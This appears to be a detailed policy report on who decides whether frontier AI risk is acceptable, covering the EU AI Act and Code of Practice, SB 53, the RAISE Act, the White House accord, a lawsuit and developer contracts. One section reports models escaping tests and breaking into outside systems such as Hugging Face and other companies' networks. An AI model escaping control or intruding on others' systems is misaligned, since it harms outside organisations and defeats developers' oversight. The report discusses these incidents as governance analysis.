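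A company that supplies a model for somebody else's high-risk system has a related duty to agree in writing with that system's provider on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The Omnibus exempts suppliers of free and open-source tools, but not suppliers of general-purpose models. It is hard to see how a developer that publishes its weights would make such an agreement with companies that download them without contacting it. Breaches of either duty can lead to fines, but Article 25, like Article 9, does not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

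### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

The rules for the most capable models are already in force. *Article 55* of the European Union's AI Act has since August 2025 required their providers to do four things:

- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing
- assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from its development, release or use
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models
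- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

The concepts of residual risk and risk acceptance come from the Code of Practice, and Article 55 mentions neither. Independent experts drafted this voluntary code for the European Commission, and companies can follow it to show compliance. Its *Safety & Security Chapter*, which covers systemic risk, commits each signatory to a process that includes an explicit decision on whether to accept the risk.

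A signatory first writes a safety framework, which under Measure 4.1 must explain how the company will decide whether each systemic risk, and the overall systemic risk, is acceptable. For each risk, the company defines measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It may use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable, but not for the four risks that the Code specifies: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

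The company must then apply its criteria with a safety margin that allows for tests that underestimate the model, improvements after the assessment, and users who get around the safeguards. Suppose a company decides that it needs stronger safeguards once a model can complete 60 per cent of a set of hacking tasks. Its past tests have underestimated models by up to 10 points, and new tools tend to add another 8 points after release. The company should then act at 60 − 10 − 8 = 42 per cent, so a model that scored 50 per cent would need the stronger safeguards. But the Code requires only an "appropriate" margin, so another company might choose 2 points instead of 18.

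The Code does not define an acceptable risk either. Signatories set their own criteria, as Norwegian oil operators do, and must justify how those criteria ensure that the risk is acceptable. The main outside standard is that the framework must be "state-of-the-art". This standard would let the AI Office object to a company whose criteria were much looser than its competitors', but it would be less useful if all the leading developers loosened their criteria together.

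The Code itself makes one commitment, on security, depend on how a model compares with its rivals. A model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. Thieves gain little from stealing a model that is worse than a free one, so the exemption is reasonable for each model separately. But every stronger open-weight release, by a signatory or anyone else, reduces the number of models that signatories have promised to protect.

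Under Measure 4.2, signatories commit to continuing a model's development, release or use only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are not acceptable, or soon will not be, the company must add safeguards, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, and repeat the assessment. This commitment is much firmer than ISO 31000 and also covers internal use. Anthropic removed a similar promise from its own policy in February 2026, but it is still committed to this one as a signatory of the Code. It can amend its criteria for acceptable risk if it logs how and why it changed its framework.

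### Who owns a systemic risk

Commitment 8 of the Code divides responsibility among four roles. A company can arrange them differently, but the AI Office will presume that it has met the requirement if it follows this pattern:

| Role | Task | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Overseeing how the company manages systemic risk | A committee of the board, or another independent body |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and responding to serious incidents | Executives who run the business that creates them, such as the head of research or of product |
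| Support and monitoring | Conducting risk assessments and monitoring the process | An executive who does not run that business, such as a chief risk officer |
| Assurance | Advising the board on whether the process is adequate | The head of internal audit, for example, with outside auditors as appropriate |

The head of product can change or delay the product but may want to launch it on time, so the Code assigns the risk assessment to a colleague who has no stake in the launch.

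The Code leaves the decision to accept residual risk to "Signatories", which are companies, and does not specify who within the company makes it. Owning a risk means managing it, and the Code doesn't give the chief risk officer a veto. A signatory must describe to the AI Office how it decided to proceed, but it could comply while leaving the decision to its chief executive, a committee or the head of product.

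### What the AI Office receives

Before putting a model on the market, a signatory writes a report on it. Measure 7.2 requires the report to justify in detail why the systemic risks are acceptable, including the safety margins, the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, and how the company made the decision. Stating those conditions is especially useful because it commits the company in advance to reconsidering if one of them occurs, at which point it must update the report. The company must also generally update the reports on its most capable models every six months.

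The report is a notification, not an application for approval. The company must give the AI Office access to it by the time the model goes on the market, with only the redactions that national security law requires. If the Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company can provide the full report up to 15 business days later, as long as it supplies an interim version with the justification. The model may therefore have millions of users before an official has read the full argument for its safety.

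Signatories to the Code commit to publishing only summaries of their frameworks and reports, and only where necessary. They may also interview lay people or consult communities when they study a risk, but the Code lists this only as one possible way to gather information.

### Who has signed

The Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 28 signatories in April 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported that Meta declined to sign. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list.

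A company that declines to sign the Code still has the duties in Article 55, and must show the Commission that it complies by "alternative adequate means". It is less clear whether the company must formally decide to accept the residual risk, since only the Code requires that decision. The company could argue that it had assessed and mitigated its systemic risks as Article 55 requires, and leave the Commission to object that the residual risk was too large.

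### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

A fine-tuner can also acquire these duties, as the European Commission (2025) explained in guidelines published shortly after the Code. According to the law firm Freshfields, this happens if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission assumes a significant effect if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. If the fine-tuner cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models.

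The software firm that fine-tuned a model on 20,000 clinicians' replies would come nowhere near this. Suppose the original model has 200 billion parameters and its developer used 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train it, so the threshold is 10²⁵. If each reply is 500 tokens (words or parts of words) long and the firm goes through the replies three times, it trains on 20,000 × 500 × 3 = 30 million tokens. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, which gives

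6 × 200 billion × 30 million = 3.6 × 10¹⁹ operations.

The firm would have to do about 280,000 times as much training to become a provider, or more than 90,000 times as much under the fallback threshold of about 3.3 × 10²⁴.

The EU intends fine-tuners to become providers only in exceptional cases, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. Even then, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), their duties are limited to the modification. The test for whether a fine-tuner becomes a provider doesn't apply to the original developer. Any later training by that developer, however large, counts as part of the same model, so the developer cannot shed responsibility for the model by training it further.

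The test is weak because computing power is a poor indicator of danger. The fine-tuning that caused emergent misalignment in GPT-4o used less computing power than the software firm's. But a company that used 10²⁵ operations to teach a model less common languages would become a provider even if it had added hardly any risk. The threshold also rises with the size of the original model, so as developers train larger models, a fine-tuner can modify them more without acquiring any duties.

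The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter criticised a related rule, under which the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has systemic risk. They had assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would be subject to the systemic risk rules, and warned that hundreds of models might exceed the threshold within a few years. They recommended that the Commission explore thresholds based on other factors, including capability. The one-third test probably has the opposite problem of covering too few models. Both problems arise because computing power is only a proxy for what the rules are meant to control.

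A company can work out how much computing power it will use before it starts training, and even a small firm can do this without a safety team. A computing-power test is therefore a sensible way to decide who must write documentation, but it is poorly suited to deciding who must check whether the safeguards still work. After an ordinary fine-tune, nobody has a provider's duties for the changed model itself. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that the original developer keeps its duties for the model unless it has explicitly excluded the EU market. If the developer has signed the Code, its safeguards must also withstand attempts to remove them by fine-tuning. It must therefore decide in advance whether it can accept the risk of changes it may never see.

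### If the AI Office disagrees

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models through the AI Office. It can demand documents and information under Article 91 of the Act. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the model through an interface or to its source code.

If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can request further safeguards under Article 93 of the AI Act. It can also request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These requests are effectively binding, because a provider that refuses risks a fine. Since the evaluation does not depend on the provider's own acceptance criteria, a provider could meet all of them and still have to withdraw its model.

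Article 93 allows the Commission to request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which contain the general duties of model providers, but it does not mention Article 55. If a provider's risk assessment is sloppy and no evaluation has found a serious danger, the Commission can fine the company but seems to have no express power to request a better assessment.

Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). This could change a company's calculations. The firm that rejected a $20 million safeguard would have been $17.5 million a year worse off with it. If the firm's annual sales were $20 billion, the largest fine would be $600 million. A 3 per cent chance of that fine each year would cost the firm $18 million a year on average, so it would do better to buy the safeguard, assuming this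 removed the chance of a fine.

Whether the chance is that high depends partly on staff. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people. The chairs of the safety chapter had wanted 100 in the Office's safety unit. A team of 36 can investigate a few models thoroughly but cannot repeat every developer's assessment. A recall is also of little use once a model's weights are public.

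### The first four months

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. The Chinese outlet Huxiu reported that there were more than 30 recipients and that the Commission had not published the full list (*欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险*, "EU sends first information requests for general-purpose AI models, focusing on systemic risk", 2026).

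Disclosures by three AI companies gave the Commission a specific reason for concern. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped from a test and broken into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Anthropic said that a Claude model had attacked three outside organisations during testing. Google reported in September that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems (Soares 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that providers should "get their house in order" and that in extreme cases the Commission could recall models (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, "EU threatens AI providers with model recall").

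The AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents became public in October. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), relaying a Euronews report, says the Office had judged the documents the companies volunteered to be insufficient. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) says that by 6 December the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January. Officially, it was still assessing the replies, and it had not opened a case against either company.

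The incidents may fall outside the Act, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. Huxiu's article argues that Article 55's duties therefore apply only once a provider releases the model. If so, a developer could accept almost any risk from an unreleased model without having to justify it to the AI Office.

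The Commission would also have good arguments. Article 55 covers systemic risks that stem from a model's development, and Stanciuc reports that the Commission might treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The guidelines also help its case because, as Orrick explains, everything a developer builds from the same large training run belongs to one model's lifecycle, both before and after release. An experimental version of a model already on sale would seem to be covered, while a model from a new training run might not be. The Commission's case could therefore depend on which models escaped. This would be an odd distinction, since an unreleased model is often more capable than a released one.

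### A right or a duty

Article 9 and Article 55 both require a provider to reduce risk, and Article 9 and the Code also require it to conclude that the remaining risk is acceptable. Neither article gives the provider a right to accept risk on behalf of others. Providers of the most capable models must be ready to defend their risk management to the Commission, which can overrule them even if they have signed the Code. Signing gives them a recognised way to demonstrate compliance, but only a European harmonised standard would create a legal presumption that they comply.

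A provider does not need permission to release a general-purpose model. Its own acceptance of the residual risk is enough, and stands unless the Commission intervenes. That acceptance does not limit what victims can claim. Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a company may have to pay for harm from a defective product even if the AI Office had raised no objection to it.

The provider also owes its justification to the AI Office, not to the people at risk. Outsiders can ask the Office to act through its channels for complaints and whistleblowers. But the patients of a hospital that criminals might attack have no vote on the acceptance criteria and cannot read the full report. If the Office reads that report and does nothing, the Act does not treat this as approval. The Office may have found the risk acceptable, or its 36 evaluators may have been working on another model.

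## How US law and government agreements allocate the decision

No American official has a power like the European Commission's to have a general-purpose model withdrawn because its risks are too high. The California and New York legislatures came close to this when each passed a bill that would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of disaster. California's governor vetoed his state's bill, and New York removed the prohibition before its law took effect. This leaves two state laws, mostly about disclosure, and some voluntary agreements between companies and the federal government.

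### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, as a stricter version of SB 53.

The law covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, including any further training. Most of the duties apply only to "large" developers, which together with their affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. The software firm that fine-tuned a model for hospitals used about 3.6 × 10¹⁹ operations and would have needed nearly three million times as many to be covered. The revenue test spares small companies the paperwork, but revenue is a poor guide to how much harm a company's model could do.

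The statute's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It must also involve a model that does one of the following:

- gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
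- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user.

This definition specifies how large the harm must be but not how likely. The firm that declined a safeguard had a model with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm, and its lawyers could argue either way about whether that chance is "material". The definition also leaves out some large harms. If a shared flaw led hospital chatbots to recommend fatal doses to 1,000 patients, the deaths might not count as a single incident. Even if they did, bad medical advice is not on the definition's list.

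The definition is stricter than the companies' own policies in one respect. It excludes information only if people can already find it in a similar form from a source other than a general-purpose model. A developer therefore can't discount its model's help with a weapon on the grounds that a rival's model gives the same help. Moonshot's standard and Anthropic's marginal risk analysis would both allow that discount to some extent.

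A large developer must write a safety framework, publish it and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, how it applies safeguards, and how it reviews both when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively internally. The law doesn't set the level of any threshold, require the company to find the remaining risk acceptable, or require it to name the person who decides. A company would probably comply if it described a process in which the chief executive reads the test results and uses her own judgment.

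The duty to comply is the strongest part of the law, because it makes the company's own criteria enforceable. If a developer writes that it will hold back any model above a certain threshold and then releases one, the state's Attorney General can sue. But the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. The firm in the example would be $17.5 million a year worse off with the safeguard, so even if its own framework required the safeguard, buying it would be worthwhile only if the firm otherwise faced 18 maximum penalties a year. Bad publicity is probably a better deterrent, and the law makes such publicity more likely by protecting whistleblowers.

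The company can also amend its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A developer that wants to avoid penalties has a motive to write vague criteria. Abrahamsen and Aven predicted similar behavior from oil companies.

Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists the other main duties. A developer must post a report before it makes a new model available, report critical safety incidents, and send the California Office of Emergency Services assessments of catastrophic risk from models in internal use, normally as a summary every three months. The office has no power to refuse a release or to order a company to stop using a model internally.

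### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, as the legislature first passed it in 2025, limited the risk itself. It prohibited large developers from deploying a model if doing so would "create an unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The developer would still have judged the risk first, but the Attorney General could have challenged that judgement in court. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* gives the maximum penalties as $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones.

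Governor Kathy Hochul approved the bill in December 2025 on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law, as Davis Polk's *New York joins California* explains. The amendments removed the prohibition and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. Cooley reports that they also removed a duty to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the audit.

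Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026)). It covers the same models as SB 53, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, and likewise requires a published framework. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, whereas California usually allows 15 days. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the law and can make rules under it, which might require developers to disclose more than California does. But without the prohibition, neither the office nor the Attorney General has a legal test for finding that a model was too dangerous to release.

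Dropping the ban was defensible. The word "unreasonable" gives a developer no figure to aim for, and a company might find out only in court, after the release, that it had violated the ban. A state prosecutor may also lack the staff to judge a model's risks. On the other hand, courts decide what is reasonable in negligence cases all the time, and the ban would have let somebody other than the developer review the decision to release a model. Disclosure helps only if the people who read it can act on it. Customers can buy from someone else, but most people whom a biological weapon would endanger aren't customers.

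### Federal pre-emption

Under the US Constitution, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, so Congress could override both of these laws with one statute. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) summarises a White House proposal that Congress pre-empt state AI laws and create no new regulatory bodies. Congress had not enacted it when AGORA collected the document on 1 July 2026.

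The administration has also tried to restrain state AI laws without Congress. IAPP describes an executive order, issued shortly before Hochul approved the RAISE Act, that relies on Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding. An executive order can make a state law expensive to keep but can't repeal it, so SB 53 and the RAISE Act stand unless Congress overrides them or a court strikes them down.

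Federal pre-emption could strengthen oversight if Congress replaced the state laws with a stricter statute, and one national standard would be easier to follow than several. New York's new office can already accept federal rules on incident reporting in place of its own, according to Davis Polk. But if Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, developers would no longer be required to follow even the criteria they wrote themselves.

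### What federal officials see before a release

In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share early versions of their AI models with the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which assesses the models' capabilities and security (GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*).

In June, President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which directs a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework for early access, in which officials can examine a new model for a maximum of thirty days before its developer releases it (De Mooy, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, 2026). Participation is voluntary, and the government gets no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026).

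Government evaluators might know a great deal about a model's dangers but be unable to stop its release. That power belongs to company executives, who may not know enough about the dangers. The evaluators can warn the company, and a company that sells to the government would find a warning from the National Security Agency hard to ignore, but it would break no rule by releasing the model anyway.

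The effect of the reviews is also hard to judge because the government has kept the framework private. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that the framework emerged from a White House meeting with the main AI companies in August. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the President in September to publish it. Officials have good reason to withhold test results that might help an attacker, but that reason hardly applies to the rules on who does the testing and what should happen after a bad result.

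### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI (now part of SpaceX) and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI.

The two-page document commits each company to four layers of control, which Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and an internal team checks that this monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

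Under the accord, the auditors judge whether the controls "are operating as intended", a much narrower question than whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Suppose a developer designs a filter to stop 199 out of every 200 determined attempts to get help with malicious software. If the filter does so, it is operating as intended, and the accord contains no criterion under which an auditor could object that one success in 200 is far too many. The auditors also cannot block a model's release. The board committee might be able to, depending on the powers the company gives it, but the accord makes the committee responsible for remedying faults and doesn't mention release decisions.

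This kind of audit would still be useful. Anthropic discovered an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, and an outside auditor who tested them regularly might have found it sooner. The accord also brings back, on a voluntary basis, the kind of outside check that New York removed from its law.

The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December, after the companies met with the administration's AI task force, the White House announced some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets them out:

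| What each company should have | By when |
|---|---|
| A team of its own staff that monitors the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| A contract with an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| A published plan, with a timetable, for technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| A meeting of independent directors about compliance, if possible | 31 January 2027 |

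The last commitment is the weakest, since the White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, says only that the companies "will aim" to have the committee meet by then. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The sequence is also slightly odd, because a company may hire its auditor a month before it has the minimum standards that the auditor would check. That might be an advantage if the auditor can criticise the standards in draft, but the companies have not promised to take such criticism into account.

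The accord is not legally binding. It creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Other laws might give its promises some force. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers, and its chairman helps lead the task force (Ruberry 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). SB 53 prohibits materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. A company that announced an audit and never held one could therefore be penalized for the false statement, though not for the risk itself.

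The task force has used sterner language than the accord. Its leaders warned companies in October that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". But Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that their first official meeting, on 15 October, did not discuss any new laws or rules. The meeting began a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle the technology. The signatories acknowledged in the accord that it may eventually make sense to turn its steps into law.

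### A federal agency as deployer

A federal agency is also a deployer when it lets a model help decide who receives a benefit, and it must follow rules from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office. The office's April 2025 memorandum, M-25-21, treats a use of AI as "high-impact" if the output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. For a high-impact use, the agency must test the system and assess its impact before using it. Afterwards it must monitor the system, keep it under human oversight and give people a way to appeal.

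The agency's chief AI officer, in coordination with other relevant officials, can waive one or more of these safeguards for a particular system. The officer must determine in writing that the safeguard would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical agency operations. The agency must report the waiver to the budget office. A different person, the authorising official, accepts the security risk of a federal information system.

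Suppose an agency handles 300,000 disability claims a year, and a model's advice leads its staff to wrongly reject 1 in every 200, or 1,500 people. If appeals correct 1,000 of these errors, 500 people lose money they were entitled to. If the chief AI officer waives the appeals because they would overwhelm the agency's staff, all 1,500 lose it. She accepts this risk on the claimants' behalf, although it doesn't affect her own income.

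An officer may waive a safeguard on finding that it would do more harm than good, which involves comparing one risk to the public with another, or that it would impede the agency, which involves weighing a risk to the public against the agency's workload. The second ground can be justified, since claimants also suffer if the agency can't process their claims, but it is much easier to abuse.

The chief AI officer's authority still has a better basis than a company's, because she works for a government the claimants can vote out, under rules the public can read, and people who lose a benefit can often challenge the decision in court. But her authority covers only the agency's own use of the model. Like the hospital, the agency cannot tell whether the same model would help a stranger make a weapon, and no waiver from her could make that risk acceptable.

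### The suit to halt development

On 12 November 2026, the consumer group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The plaintiffs want to block further development of the most advanced models, according to *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, 2026). They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity. In effect, they are asking a court to overturn the companies' decision to accept a risk to the public.

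The main law of this kind, California's Unfair Competition Law, suits that purpose because it lets a court order a company to stop an unfair practice, whereas a claim for damages would normally have to wait until somebody had been hurt. California courts have used several tests of unfairness, one of which weighs the harm to the alleged victims against the usefulness of the practice. A judge who applied this test to the firm that declined a safeguard would start from society's expected loss of $100 million a year rather than the $5 million the firm had counted.

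The leaders' warnings help show that the companies knew about the danger. They are weaker evidence that any particular model is too dangerous, because an executive can believe that AI might threaten humanity but that his company's next model won't. He can also say that he gave the warning to encourage regulation.

Another legal obstacle is that, since 2004, private plaintiffs under this law have had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice, and a future catastrophe has not yet caused such a loss. The nonprofits may still be able to sue, because the California Supreme Court held in 2023, in a case that a doctors' association brought against the insurer Aetna, that an organisation can sue if it spent its own resources countering the practice.

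California courts can also refuse to issue orders under this law if doing so would require them to settle complicated questions of economic policy, and halting the development of leading AI models would surely raise such questions. The companies can add that the state already considered the matter and chose to require disclosure in SB 53. That argument is fair but not decisive, since under California precedent a practice isn't permitted merely because the legislature has failed to forbid it.

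Even a sympathetic judge would find the order hard to write. It would have to define "most advanced", provide a way to check compliance inside the companies, and state what evidence would end the halt. It would bind the five defendants but not Moonshot or any other developer, so the defendants would probably argue, as Anthropic does about pausing alone, that a halt would give the lead to less careful companies. That argument is weaker here than for a company pausing alone, because the five could at least no longer cite one another as a reason to continue.

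A court is an imperfect place to make this decision. A judge knows far less about models than the developers do and hears only the evidence the parties bring. But she has no stake in the launch date, can compel the companies to hand over documents, and normally has to give public reasons. Outsiders can also put their case to her without the company's permission.

### Who decides without a licence

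A licensing requirement would make the developer persuade an official before releasing a model. Without one, the release is lawful unless a specific law forbids it, so the developer's decision takes effect immediately. Anyone who objects has to find such a law and prove that the developer broke it, largely with evidence that the developer holds.

SB 53 lets the developer choose who within the company makes the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make it. California can penalise the company for departing from its published framework, but it cannot replace the company's judgment of how much risk Californians should bear with its own. SB 53 does not require a framework from a developer with less than $500 million in revenue, so such a developer can release an equally capable model without any written criteria.

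## What contracts can and cannot transfer

Where the law lets the developer decide whether to release a model, contracts determine what customers may do with it, who can switch it off, and who pays for some of the losses. They can't settle whether a stranger should bear the risk, because the stranger hasn't agreed to them.

Most business customers accept a developer's standard terms. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* apply to companies that use its models or build products on them. OpenAI has a main contract, and its *Service terms* (2026) add rules for particular products. OpenAI issued one version of the main contract in May 2025. According to ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks companies' terms, a newer version took effect in January 2026 and still limits what a customer can recover to twelve months' payments. ConductAtlas also gives June 2025 as the effective date of Anthropic's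 terms.

Google develops models and runs a cloud platform that rents out computing power, its own models and other companies' models. Meta's licence for Llama 4, a family of open-weight models, dates from April 2025.

| Clause | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google Cloud | Meta's Llama 4 licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | June 2025 | May 2025; service terms November 2026 | 2025, with 2026 updates | April 2025 |
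| Use restrictions | Usage policy; supported countries; no building of competing models | Usage policies; no competing models; no bypassing of safeguards | Use policy; no high-risk activities | Use policy; separate licence for companies with over 700 million monthly users |
| Disclaimer | "As is"; no promise of accuracy | Matches its documentation; otherwise "as is" | No warranties beyond those stated | "As is" |
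| Liability cap | 12 months' fees | 12 months' payments, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct | 12 months' fees | No liability for lost profits or indirect losses |
| Developer covers | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims, for listed AI services | Nothing |
| Main exclusions | Customer's data; combination with other technology | Disabled safety features; altered output | Customer's breach; combination with other technology | None needed |
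| Customer covers | Claims over its inputs or forbidden uses | Claims over its content, its own product or forbidden uses | Claims over its materials or forbidden uses | Any claim over its use or distribution |
| Fine-tuning | Customer's modifications lose the indemnity | Customer needs rights to its training files | Customer's modifications lose the indemnity | Modified models that others receive must have "Llama" in their names |
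| Power to stop | Suspension for misuse, attacks, legal reasons or higher costs | Suspension for misuse, legal reasons or a security emergency | Suspension for misuse, legal reasons or security | Licence ends after a breach; user must delete its copies |

### How the clauses affect the decision

A use restriction keeps part of the decision with the developer, because the customer may not accept the risk of a use that the policy forbids, however well the customer understands that risk. OpenAI, for example, states that its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition. Practice Source reports that since October 2025 OpenAI's usage policy has also ruled out tailored medical advice "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". The hospital's chatbot might well break that rule if it told patients how many painkillers to take with no nurse checking its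 answers.

Restrictions also affect who pays. Under the May 2025 contract, a customer that breaks OpenAI's policies must cover any resulting third-party claims against OpenAI. A broad restriction therefore protects the developer financially even if the developer never checks whether customers comply.

A disclaimer moves losses to the customer. Anthropic doesn't promise that its models' answers are accurate, and it makes customers responsible for judging whether the answers suit their purpose and whether a person should review them. Customers must also warn their own users to check factual claims. These warnings are fair, but they contain no error rates, so a hospital that can tolerate one dangerous answer in 2,000 but not one in 200 can't tell from them whether the model is safe enough.

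OpenAI similarly holds customers responsible for the actions of AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user, and requires customers to provide oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences". Google extended its use restrictions to AI agents in October 2026, according to ConductAtlas. Customers can reasonably be held responsible for the access they give an agent, but they may also have to answer for behaviour that only the developer could have prevented.

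An indemnity, a promise to cover another party's losses or legal claims, can move some of the loss back to the developer. Anthropic and OpenAI promise this only for intellectual property claims. If a model's answer copies a protected photograph, the developer may have to cover the customer's losses, but it makes no such promise if the answer injures a patient. Google also limits its promise to listed services, and the foundation models on its April 2026 list are all its own (Google Cloud, 2026). A customer that runs another company's model on Google's servers would have to seek protection from that company.

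A customer can lose this protection by fine-tuning the model. The older OpenAI *Business Terms* excluded claims that arose from fine-tuning by anyone other than OpenAI. The current service terms exclude cases where the customer had no right to use its fine-tuning files, or disabled or ignored safety features. These exclusions are reasonable for copyright, since the customer chose the data. But Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms don't require a fine-tuner to repeat the developer's misuse tests, so the software firm and the developer would have to negotiate that separately.

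A developer that reserves the right to suspend service can still stop providing the model. Anthropic's listed grounds for suspending a customer do not include danger to the public in itself, whereas OpenAI's older terms included a credible risk of harm to third parties. This difference probably matters little in practice, because Anthropic provides its services "as available" and does not promise customers any particular model, so it could presumably withdraw a dangerous one the same day. It accepts no liability for losses caused by a suspension, so a hospital that relied on the chatbot at night would need its own backup.

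### A $5 million claim

Suppose the software firm paid the developer $600,000 over the past twelve months. The firm's chatbot tells a patient to take far too much of a painkiller, the patient is badly injured, and a court orders the firm to pay her $5 million. The firm believes a flaw in the original model was to blame and tries to recover the money from the developer.

With a cap of twelve months' fees, the customer can recover at most $600,000, leaving a loss of at least $4.4 million. It may recover nothing, because the developer can point out that it did not promise accuracy and argue that money owed to a patient is an indirect loss, which the contract excludes. Anthropic and OpenAI also send such disputes to arbitration, which is usually private, so other customers with the same problem may never hear about it.

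If the $5 million claim were for copyright infringement, the indemnity would apply instead. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI caps it, so the developer would pay the whole $5 million. But if an arbitrator decided that 40 per cent of the claim arose from the firm's own fine-tuning data, the firm would pay $2 million under an exclusion like Anthropic's, and the developer would pay $3 million.

The injured patient might also sue the developer directly. The cap would not limit her claim, because she never agreed to it. If she won $5 million, the developer could seek reimbursement from the software firm. Under OpenAI's 2025 contract, a customer must cover third-party claims related to its own application, and the cap doesn't apply to this indemnity either. But if the software firm had only $2 million, it could not pay the full amount, and the developer would still lose $3 million.

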